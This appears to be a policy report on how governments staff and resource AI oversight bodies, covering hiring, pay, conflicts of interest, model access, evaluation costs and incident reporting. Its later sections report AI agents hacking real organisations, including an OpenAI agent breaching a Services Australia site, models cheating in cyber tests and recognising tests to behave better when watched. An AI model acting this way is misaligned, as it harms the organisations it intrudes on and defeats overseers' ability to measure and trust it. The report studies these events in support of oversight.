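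The AI Office's staff figures are confusing because they count different groups of people. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave the largest figure, more than 140, in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. She said that over 40 of these staff worked in the AI safety unit and that most of them had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office also promotes AI research, robotics, innovation and the use of AI in health care, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Many of its staff therefore have little to do with enforcing the law.

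In July 2026, Stan gave the size of the evaluation unit as 36. This seems to be the same safety unit that the New York Times put at about 40 people two months later, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The figures could differ because people joined or left, or because the sources counted temporary staff differently.

The best figure for enforcement staff is probably 71, from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It combines the safety unit with the unit for regulation and compliance. It still slightly overstates how many people oversee frontier models, since the compliance unit has other duties under the Act.

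*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 additional people who would start monitoring AI companies in August, but no other count shows the office growing by that many at the time. The 38 may be the existing safety unit, or the roughly 40 new posts that the Commission expects to add in 2027.

The EU's AI Office grew more slowly than the European Commission had planned. In May 2024, shortly before the office opened, the Commission announced that it would have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office had about 85 staff that December, more than 125 in the autumn of 2025 and just over 140 in 2026. Low pay by industry standards and slow hiring procedures explain part of the delay.

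### Demands for more staff and money

The most ambitious European demand came from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called for more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. His benchmark was the Commission's promise to expand the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to 200 people. In mid-2026 the two units had about a third of that number. That autumn, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, Voss said that enforcement was still not at the level he would like.

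In a 2026 open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to reach 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended the same number. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that this was a minimum for supervising general-purpose models. The 160 should therefore be compared with the 71 people in the two enforcement units, or the 40 or so in the safety unit. Comparing it with the office's total of 140 would wrongly suggest that the Commission had almost reached the target.

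The Commission's own plans are more modest. It expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111 people if it fills every post and nobody leaves. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the Commission had also planned to hire 53 people, partly to handle the enforcement work it was moving from national authorities to Brussels. Some of the new staff will therefore do new work rather than relieve the people who already watch the largest models.

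The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. Of this, $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The request almost matches the Institute for Progress's limited version and would pay for about 59 posts at the institute's rates. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how much better AI had become at cyberattacks.

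Congress has considered giving CAISI both less and much more than the White House requested. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, which is less than the request. The bill would only authorise the spending, because Congress provides the money through separate spending bills.

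Obernolte thinks that CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year, which would pay for about 219 posts. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources but did not name a sum. Obernolte's $100 million would be about an eighth of one percent of the $81 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for the departments and agencies in that bill.

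Even the limited version costs more than $20 million, so the uncertainty that made Obernolte withdraw his amendment is a weak reason to stay at that figure. The uncertainty is real, though, since a different support ratio alone could nearly double the Institute for Progress's estimate. Congress could approve the White House's $27 million now and decide on the rest after seeing what the centre can do with it.

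### The case against judging capacity by headcount

Voss wrote in 2024 that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI, because UK AISI had more than 150 staff and the AI Office had about 30 working on the AI Act. This estimate treats all employees as equally useful and compares a whole institute, including its policy and operations staff, with part of an office.

A few experts can make a large difference. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* pointed out that, within three months of its founding, UK AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. The EU AI Office, after more than 100 days, still had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had an adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European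 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Expert judgment can also matter more than the number of staff. The FDA had only about a dozen medical reviewers when one of them, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide because she doubted the evidence from Merrell, the company seeking approval, and ten more reviewers who trusted that evidence would not have helped.

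Headcounts also leave out many of the resources a body can use. UK AISI says it has access to leading models before their release, more than £15 million for research grants and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and may appoint some of them to evaluate models. It also planned to spend €9.08 million on outside technical help with assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. And it runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may reveal problems that testing would miss.

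According to the Institute for Progress, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the AI model Mythos weeks after its release. Hiring more people would not have given the agency access.

Some campaigners now ask for specific abilities as well as more staff. In November 2026 Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about test results and the computing power they use. A ministry can meet a staffing target by hiring generalists, but it needs people with the right skills to check these claims.

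The number of staff still matters when several things happen at once. If an incident investigation takes six people and a thorough evaluation of a new model takes eight, a unit of 36 could handle two of each and have eight people left to read safety documents, answer companies' questions and brief the Commission's leaders. A third incident would force the unit to drop some of this work. Incidents can come to light in quick succession. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and within two weeks Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing.

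## Recruiting and keeping technical experts

Governments do not always fill the posts they approve. In 2023, the Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist, but seven were still empty in February 2026. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was reorganising, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

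The armed services share advice on responsible AI through a council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The vacancies may explain only part of this, because the plan gave some tasks to other offices. Officials blamed the vacancies on the reorganisation and did not mention a lack of applicants, so higher pay alone might not have filled the posts.

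### From an approved post to the first day at work

Before an agency can advertise a job, it has to decide what skills the job needs and which pay grade it belongs in. To know how many AI specialists it lacks, it also has to identify which of its jobs make up its AI workforce. In December 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had still not fully done this.

Ordinary hiring for US federal jobs takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. A security clearance typically takes two to six months, and sometimes longer. If the agency starts the clearance only after choosing someone, that person waits five to nine months in all. Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which lets a recruit start while the check continues, but they use this option unevenly.

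The UK AI Security Institute puts candidates through a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews, according to its August job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). The successful candidate also needs a security clearance, for which people should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

The EU's AI Office has more formal requirements. In July 2026 it invited applications for about 40 posts enforcing the AI Act. Applicants must be EU citizens who know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to work in it, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They register in a general recruitment database, fill in a separate form and must pass a multiple-choice test before they can start. Completing these steps does not guarantee a job, and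 the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. Applications closed on 8 September for jobs starting in 2027, so successful applicants could wait four to fifteen months.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that people had taken other jobs while the AI Office processed their applications. The US Presidential Management Fellows programme, which recruited graduates until 2025, also lost many candidates before they were hired. The government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), chose the finalists, and other agencies decided whether to hire them. Over the programme's last ten years, about half the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests this was because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and because they took so long that some finalists probably gave up.

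The Trump administration tried to avoid such delays with the US Tech Force, a scheme to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years. Agencies could skip the usual ranking of applicants. When the administration announced the scheme in December 2025, it hoped recruits could start as soon as March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). But WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) reports that the first recruit started only in May. That month, agencies had hired about 200 people, ten of whom had started work.

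By mid-November, the number of Tech Force engineers at work had reached about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's technology chief complained that recruits waited too long between an offer and their first day. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring harder, and the government then temporarily put him on leave.

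### The pay gap

| Employer | Annual pay | Top pay as a share of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, 2025 job postings | $55,000–$120,000 | 12% |
| UK AISI, August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) | 20% |
| US federal government, top of the general scale, 2025 | $195,200 | 20% |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff, 2025 | Can exceed $1 million | – |

The AI Office and company figures come from Transformer, which reported that a few company pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These packages usually include shares, which may lose value. EU staff pay little tax, so the AI Office's salaries are worth more than they appear.

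The pay gap is smaller for beginners. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy to the United States, said in 2024 that a junior technologist with a master's degree would start on $65,000 to $80,000. He thought an AI company in Silicon Valley might offer a couple of hundred thousand, about three times as much (Levin, 2024, *First stop on the road to regulating AI?*). For a senior researcher, companies pay at least five times as much as the government in Britain and the United States, and eight times as much as the AI Office. Governments therefore struggle most to hire the people who would lead their technical teams.

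UK AISI reduces the gap by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the highest level, staff earn a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles their pay. The government contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to their pensions but nothing on the allowance, which saves it about £20,000 a year for each person at that level compared with paying the whole amount as salary.

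Matching the companies' salaries would cost far more. If the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre raised the salaries of 50 specialists from $195,200 to $1 million, it would need an extra $40 million a year, four times its regular budget. Governments therefore have to attract people in other ways. UK AISI offers access to models before their release and influence over policy. De Graaf appealed to recruits' wish to tell their children that they had helped put AI to good use. Such appeals work best on people who can afford to earn less.

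### Three ways of building a team

Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, told Transformer that the institute could act like "great startups within government" because its design freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. According to the Centre for Future Generations, both the British and the American institutes treated recruits' experience at leading AI companies as a measure of hiring success. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, but the residence rule for security clearances may still exclude recent arrivals in Britain.

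UK AISI's growth to about 250 staff in less than two years is good evidence that it can attract specialists, but weaker evidence that it can keep them, because the headcount excludes people who left and were replaced. Freedom from bureaucracy is also only one of its advantages over the AI Office, since it started with more than twice the budget and had no law to enforce.

The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. It attracted some well-qualified people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from UK AISI, and at least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. The position of lead scientific adviser stayed empty for at least nine months after applications closed in December 2024.

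Pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slowed recruitment further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this balance and thinks it is an unwritten political expectation. The citizenship requirement may matter more. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are few European AI experts and that many of them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

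The new contracts will make it hard to keep people for long, because they last a year at first and the European Commission can extend them only to six years in total. Anyone who joins in 2027 must therefore leave or move to another kind of post by 2033.

The United States hired AI specialists quickly and then lost most of them. President Biden's AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 in the year to October 2024, and officials planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, according to Lawfare. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reported that most of the recruits had gone by April 2025. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to recruit about 250 of them, estimated that 10 percent, or about 25 people, remained, according to The Independent.

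According to Brookings, agencies could easily dismiss many of the recruits because they were still on probation when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. Faster hiring would have let more of them finish probation before the change of government. But probation was only part of the problem, as almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff left federal jobs in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). Even a full Tech Force of 1,000 would replace only about one in twenty of them.

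The first Tech Force recruits will finish their two years in 2028, so nobody yet knows how many will stay. OPM says its director, Scott Kupor, expects many to leave for private companies. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives would give people on such schemes a quicker route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI similarly proposes letting agencies hire former Tech Force members without an open competition for up to three years.

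The Talent Surge and the Tech Force are also imperfect guides to staffing a regulator, since both were largely meant to help the government use AI. LawAI notes that the Tech Force's list of typical projects does not include testing AI models, although its recruits could do that work.

### Fellowships, secondments and training

The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for technologists early in their careers, has a better record of keeping people. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2024), which runs the fellowship, reported before the 2025 cuts that 97 percent of those who joined in 2022 stayed for the full two years, and that 95 percent of the graduates planned to remain in government. Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) reports that another 71 fellows graduated in July 2026. The 2024 intake was 70, so if the graduates are mostly the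 same people, few of that intake left during the cuts.

The Digital Corps fellowship avoided the problem that lost the Presidential Management Fellows programme half its finalists. GSA employed the fellows itself and matched them with agencies after asking both sides what they wanted, so everyone who won a place had a job. However, the scheme was much smaller, which made matching easier, and fellows who plan to stay may still leave.

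A secondment lends someone from one employer to another for a fixed time. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel reports that British departments borrow specialists from finance companies, and that Singapore also sends its civil servants to work in companies. Canada hopes to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service through a similar exchange. Von Knebel describes how these schemes work but does not measure what the departments learned. He warns that borrowing experts can make a regulator more dependent on industry unless its permanent staff learn from the secondees, who take their knowledge with them when they leave. A regulator could pair each secondee with a permanent employee who will take over the work.

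University researchers are another source of temporary staff. An American law lets universities lend employees to federal agencies for two years, with a possible extension to four. The researchers keep their university jobs, and the agency avoids borrowing staff from a company it may have to test. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because AI companies fund some academic research.

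Regulators can retrain existing inspectors, who have knowledge that AI researchers lack. An experienced inspector of medical devices, for instance, already knows how hospitals work and which mistakes injure patients. After some training in statistics, she could check whether the people in an AI scanner's test data resemble the patients it will be used on, but she could not build a test for an AI model that attacks computer networks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Levin in 2024 that many AI safety jobs do not need rare qualifications, because testers can write their prompts in plain English. However, tests in which a model works with software tools for hours need skilled engineers to set them up. There is little evidence on how well retrained inspectors perform, so a regulator should try this on a small scale first.

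### Lawyers, economists and sector specialists

AI researchers can find out what a model does, but a regulator also has to decide whether it breaks the law and what to do about it. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Levin that governments should hire economists and anthropologists too, since AI affects so many parts of life.

Two of the four kinds of staff the AI Office sought in its July 2026 call were legal officers with experience of investigations or compliance checks, and paralegals to organise evidence and track deadlines. A sound technical finding may be worthless in court if the regulator obtained it unlawfully or never let the company respond. The Office also sought operations staff to follow up unanswered letters and missed deadlines, which would otherwise take up some of the researchers' time.

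Economists can work out whether a penalty is large enough to change a company's behaviour. Suppose a company would gain €40 million by skipping a safety test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. A fine of €100 million would cost it only €25 million on average, so it would still profit from skipping the test. The fine would have to exceed €160 million to remove that profit.

Specialists in a particular danger or industry decide what to test. The Commission's list of technical skills includes knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, computer security, and the social effects of AI. A biologist can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook. Engineers rely on these specialists, and lawyers who write a rule about computing power rely on engineers to tell them whether companies can get around it.

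### Hiring from AI companies and losing staff to them

People who have worked at AI companies know how developers train models, which internal records exist and what a safety report might leave out. A regulator that refused to hire them would exclude many of the best-informed candidates. But they may have friends at their old company, own its shares or hope to return. Von Knebel notes that a regulator can come to favour an industry simply because its staff regard industry experts as colleagues or defer to their status.

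Research on the movement of staff between government and industry, often called the revolving door, is mixed. According to von Knebel, some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. The hope of a good job later may also encourage officials to learn their field well. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who went on to work in industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. If the same is true of AI specialists, short appointments are riskier, because the final year is half of a two-year term.

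The Tech Force has made the dispute more urgent in the United States. About 30 companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and xAI, agreed to support it. Some of its managers will be on leave from these companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that staff own only after several years, so some managers will receive shares while they work for the government. A criminal law generally forbids federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work.

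In March 2026 the Justice Department decided that employees could generally keep such shares. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argues that the shares reward earlier work, so they are not payment for government service, and that almost nobody would join if they had to give them up. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a campaign group, objected that the recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer", according to Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

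Kupor's argument addresses who is paying the employee, but an employee who holds shares still has an incentive to protect their value. Federal employees may not take part in decisions that would directly affect their own finances, as Fortune (2026) notes, and Kupor has promised further safeguards. These rules may be enough for an engineer who repairs an agency's old software, but they would be much more disruptive at an evaluation institute. If three of its eight evaluators held shares in one AI company, the other five would have to do all the testing of that company's models. They should probably do all the testing of competitors' models too, since a bad result for a competitor could make their three colleagues' shares more valuable.

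Selling the shares, known as divestment, removes this problem, but employees can sell only shares they already own. They would have to give up the rest or get the company to pay them out early. A government could reasonably require this of evaluators while letting software engineers keep their shares, although it would then lose some candidates for the jobs that are hardest to fill.

A cooling-off period bars former officials from working for the companies they oversaw. Von Knebel warns that it can deter people from joining the government. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a company gives up about $1.6 million by working for two years at the top ordinary federal salary. A year's ban on working for any AI company could add up to $1 million to that loss. The government could pay former staff during the ban, or make it shorter and limit it to companies whose cases they had handled.

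Regulators can take some precautions before staff leave. American law already bars officials from decisions affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. A regulator could go further and move staff on fixed-term contracts off enforcement cases in their last months, when the evidence suggests they are most tempted to favour a future employer. It could also reserve its longest post-employment bans for the people who decide on fines, since engineers who build tests have fewer chances to do such favours.

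## Getting access to AI systems and testing them

Even the best evaluators can test only what a company gives them access to. They will learn much less from a week with a public chatbot than from three months with an unreleased model and its developer's internal records.

### Levels of access

Evaluators with "black-box" access send a model requests and see only what it produces. With "white-box" access they can also look inside the model or change how it works. A public body may need documents and witnesses as well.

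| Level of access | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How does the model treat ordinary customers? | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Early version, before release | Is the next model more dangerous than the last? | Changes the developer makes after the test |
| Version with few or no safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them |
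| Full written reasoning, and the ability to train the model further | Did the model break a rule by accident? Can a little training bring back a dangerous ability? | Whatever the model works out without writing it down |
| Model internals | Does the model register that it is in a test, even if it never writes so? | Signals that researchers cannot yet interpret |
| Company records | What did the company's own tests find, and what has the model done inside the company? | Events that nobody recorded |
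| Staff interviews | Why did the company accept a risk, and did anyone object? | Things that staff do not know or are afraid to discuss |

The level of access evaluators need depends on what they are testing. The public product is enough to check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine when a user asks. To find out whether a model could help attack a power grid, evaluators need a version without safeguards, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time.

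Other facts exist only in company records. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was an internal system without the usual safeguards, so testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed what the agent had done.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get every level of access in the table, down to model internals. It also proposes a parity rule, under which evaluators would get the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they do not need it. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from such a rule. Parity would still suit a small regulator, which could ask what the company's testers had used instead of working out its own list, but it would help less if the company's own testing was shallow.

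### Companies' concerns about secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are very expensive to create, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Internal records may reveal training methods to competitors.

Evaluators can do much of their work without having a copy of the model. The company keeps the model on its own computers and evaluators connect to it remotely, even to measure its internals. Apollo Research suggests isolated facilities for the most sensitive tests but leaves the technical details to future research, so its claim that deep access is compatible with secrecy is not yet fully supported.

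Remote access also lets the company watch the tests. The company could learn which questions about biological weapons a government considers most dangerous, or train its next model to pass the tests. A sealed facility that neither side controls alone would protect both sides, but somebody has to build it before an urgent case arrives.

An accident in Britain gives companies another reason for caution. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off.

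UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, so a model that appeared in August or September might have missed its most important tests. Companies had similar accidents during their own testing, so leaving all testing to them would not remove the risk. But a government that sets up a testing laboratory needs to pay for security staff from the start.

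### One test from request to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks, and an evaluation institute wants to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. They first agree on which version the institute will test, for how long, who may see the results and whether the institute may publish them. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary arrangements like this in 2024. When access is voluntary, the developer can refuse it or offer too little time, but the EU's AI Office can demand access by law.

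Test results can depend on which version of a model the testers receive. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If UK AISI had received only the earlier version, it would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

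Engineers then connect the model to a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from other systems. A sandbox can let the model escape, and it can also leak information to the model. In one experiment, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox. Despite the engineers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

The institute also has to choose which exercises to use. In a "capture the flag" task, the model must break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden code, which tests one or two skills at a time. A "cyber range" imitates a whole network. UK AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Capture-the-flag tasks alone cannot show whether a model can combine its skills. A range tests this, but an early obstacle can stop a model before it reaches the steps it is good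 at.

After deciding how much computing power each attempt may use, the institute runs the tests. Experts then read the records, because scores alone are unreliable. UK AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber tests. In one case, according to UK AISI, staff had accidentally made an exercise impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. An automatic score would have recorded this only as a failure. The institute's software for detecting cheating probably misses some cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimums.

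Finally, the institute advises the developer and ministers. In a useful report, evaluators state what the model did, what resources they needed to make it do so and what they had no time to try. If the agreement and the secure connection take a week each, only two of the four weeks remain for testing, reading and writing, and the advice may arrive after the release.

### How cheap tests understate cyber abilities

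AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Using more tokens lets an agent work longer on a problem but costs more, so evaluators usually set a limit. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that this limit can hide much of what a model can do.

The institute measures a cyber task by how long a skilled human would need to complete it. The best models could complete tasks of about two hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

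McFadyen and colleagues describe cyber tests in which ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The test software showed the models whether they had succeeded. About 8 percent of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

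Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so a low token limit also makes progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the growth trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. For example, a minister who thought abilities were doubling every five months might need to plan for them doubling every three months.

Extra tokens do not help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can try a stolen password to see whether it opens an account. The finding is therefore a poor guide to biology, where checking an idea may take weeks in a laboratory.

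The first increase in the limit is affordable, although it raises the cost of testing. The 71 tasks could use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model at the higher limit, compared with about 0.9 billion at the lower one. If a million tokens cost $5, the maximum bill would rise from about $4,400 to $89,000. An institute that tested two versions each of ten models a year for five dangers, with similar costs for each danger, could pay up to $8.9 million instead of $444,000. The Institute for Progress allowed less than $6 million a year for all computing at its fully equipped American centre.

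The actual cost would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. However, UK AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens. At the same assumed price, one attempt using two billion tokens would cost $10,000.

Governments should base computing budgets on the number of models they expect to test and the length of the tasks, and keep a reserve for further testing of any model that does unexpectedly well. They can save money by running cheap tests first and spending more only where results are still improving. The cheap tests remain useful because they indicate what a petty criminal could afford to do, while the expensive ones are closer to what a hostile government could do.

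### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected an official test. An AI model can change its behaviour during a test without anyone programming it to, if it is good enough at understanding its situation to notice that a task looks artificial.

Models now often recognise tests, which makes their behaviour harder to measure. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that every model in one study could reliably tell the study's test scenarios from real use when asked to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

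A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the share of cases in which the model secretly broke rules rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In another comparison, they inserted such passages and the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

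A model's written reasoning does not always show that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found internal signs of Mythos Preview recognising a test in 6.5 percent of cases, but the model wrote this down in only 0.8 percent. Both experiments needed more than black-box access, so they support Apollo's case for such access. But researchers can interpret only some of what happens inside a model, so finding no such signs would not prove that the model had failed to recognise the test.

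When a model can tell that it is being tested, some results are less reliable than others. If it completes a simulated cyberattack, it has the ability whether or not it recognised the simulation. If it fails, it may have held back, and if it behaves well, it may have done so because it recognised the test. A regulator should give more weight to results that reveal a danger than to results that suggest safety, and should compare test results with records of how the model behaves in use.

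### What happened when Claude Mythos appeared

The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a test of whether governments could respond quickly to a sudden improvement in AI. UK AISI already had a team, a set of cyber tests and a working relationship with the company, and it found that the model was much better than earlier ones at multi-step cyberattacks. In May, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the trend it had previously forecast, although it could not yet tell whether this was a one-off jump.

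The US government improvised, and the Institute for Progress noted that the government's cybersecurity agency still lacked access to the model weeks later. The agency's staff therefore could not test it on the kinds of software they were supposed to help protect.

Australia's Home Affairs department was less concerned about access. It told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix basic weaknesses in their security, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is sensible advice for an office that has to protect its own computers, but a national cybersecurity agency also has to decide which warnings to send to thousands of others, so it needs to know what the new model can find.

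Such an agency may not need to run the model itself if evaluators elsewhere in government can share their results quickly. Governments can settle most of this in advance, including which agencies get access, who holds the necessary clearances and who pays for the tests.

### The Medicare breach and incident reporting

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one government body, then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

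*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the next three months using documents given to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

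| Stage | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). An official review also criticised when and how OpenAI disclosed it. But PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found faults on the government's side too. The government's procedures were designed for malicious hackers, and officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond the technical repair.

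The review recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and new legislation could follow in 2027.

Some other governments already have reporting rules. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. California and New York have their own reporting laws.

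| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline once the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
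| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours |

These rules might not have helped Australia. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably falls outside it. The European code does cover serious cyber breaches, but a report to EU authorities would not automatically reach the Australian government. Australia needs either its own reporting rule or an agreement that governments receiving such reports will share them.

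A short deadline would not have removed most of the delay. If OpenAI had reported within three days of recording the breach, the government would have heard 26 days earlier, but the first 54 days would have passed anyway. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. It should also cover serious near misses. The agent's failed attempt on the first government body might have been a useful warning if someone had noticed it that morning.

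The more events a law covers, the more staff the government needs to read the reports. Suppose a regulator receives 400 reports a year and spends half a day on each. Forty of them need another ten days of work each, and four lead to investigations that each take six people 30 days. The total is 1,320 working days a year, or six full-time staff working 220 days each. The four investigations take up more than half of that time.

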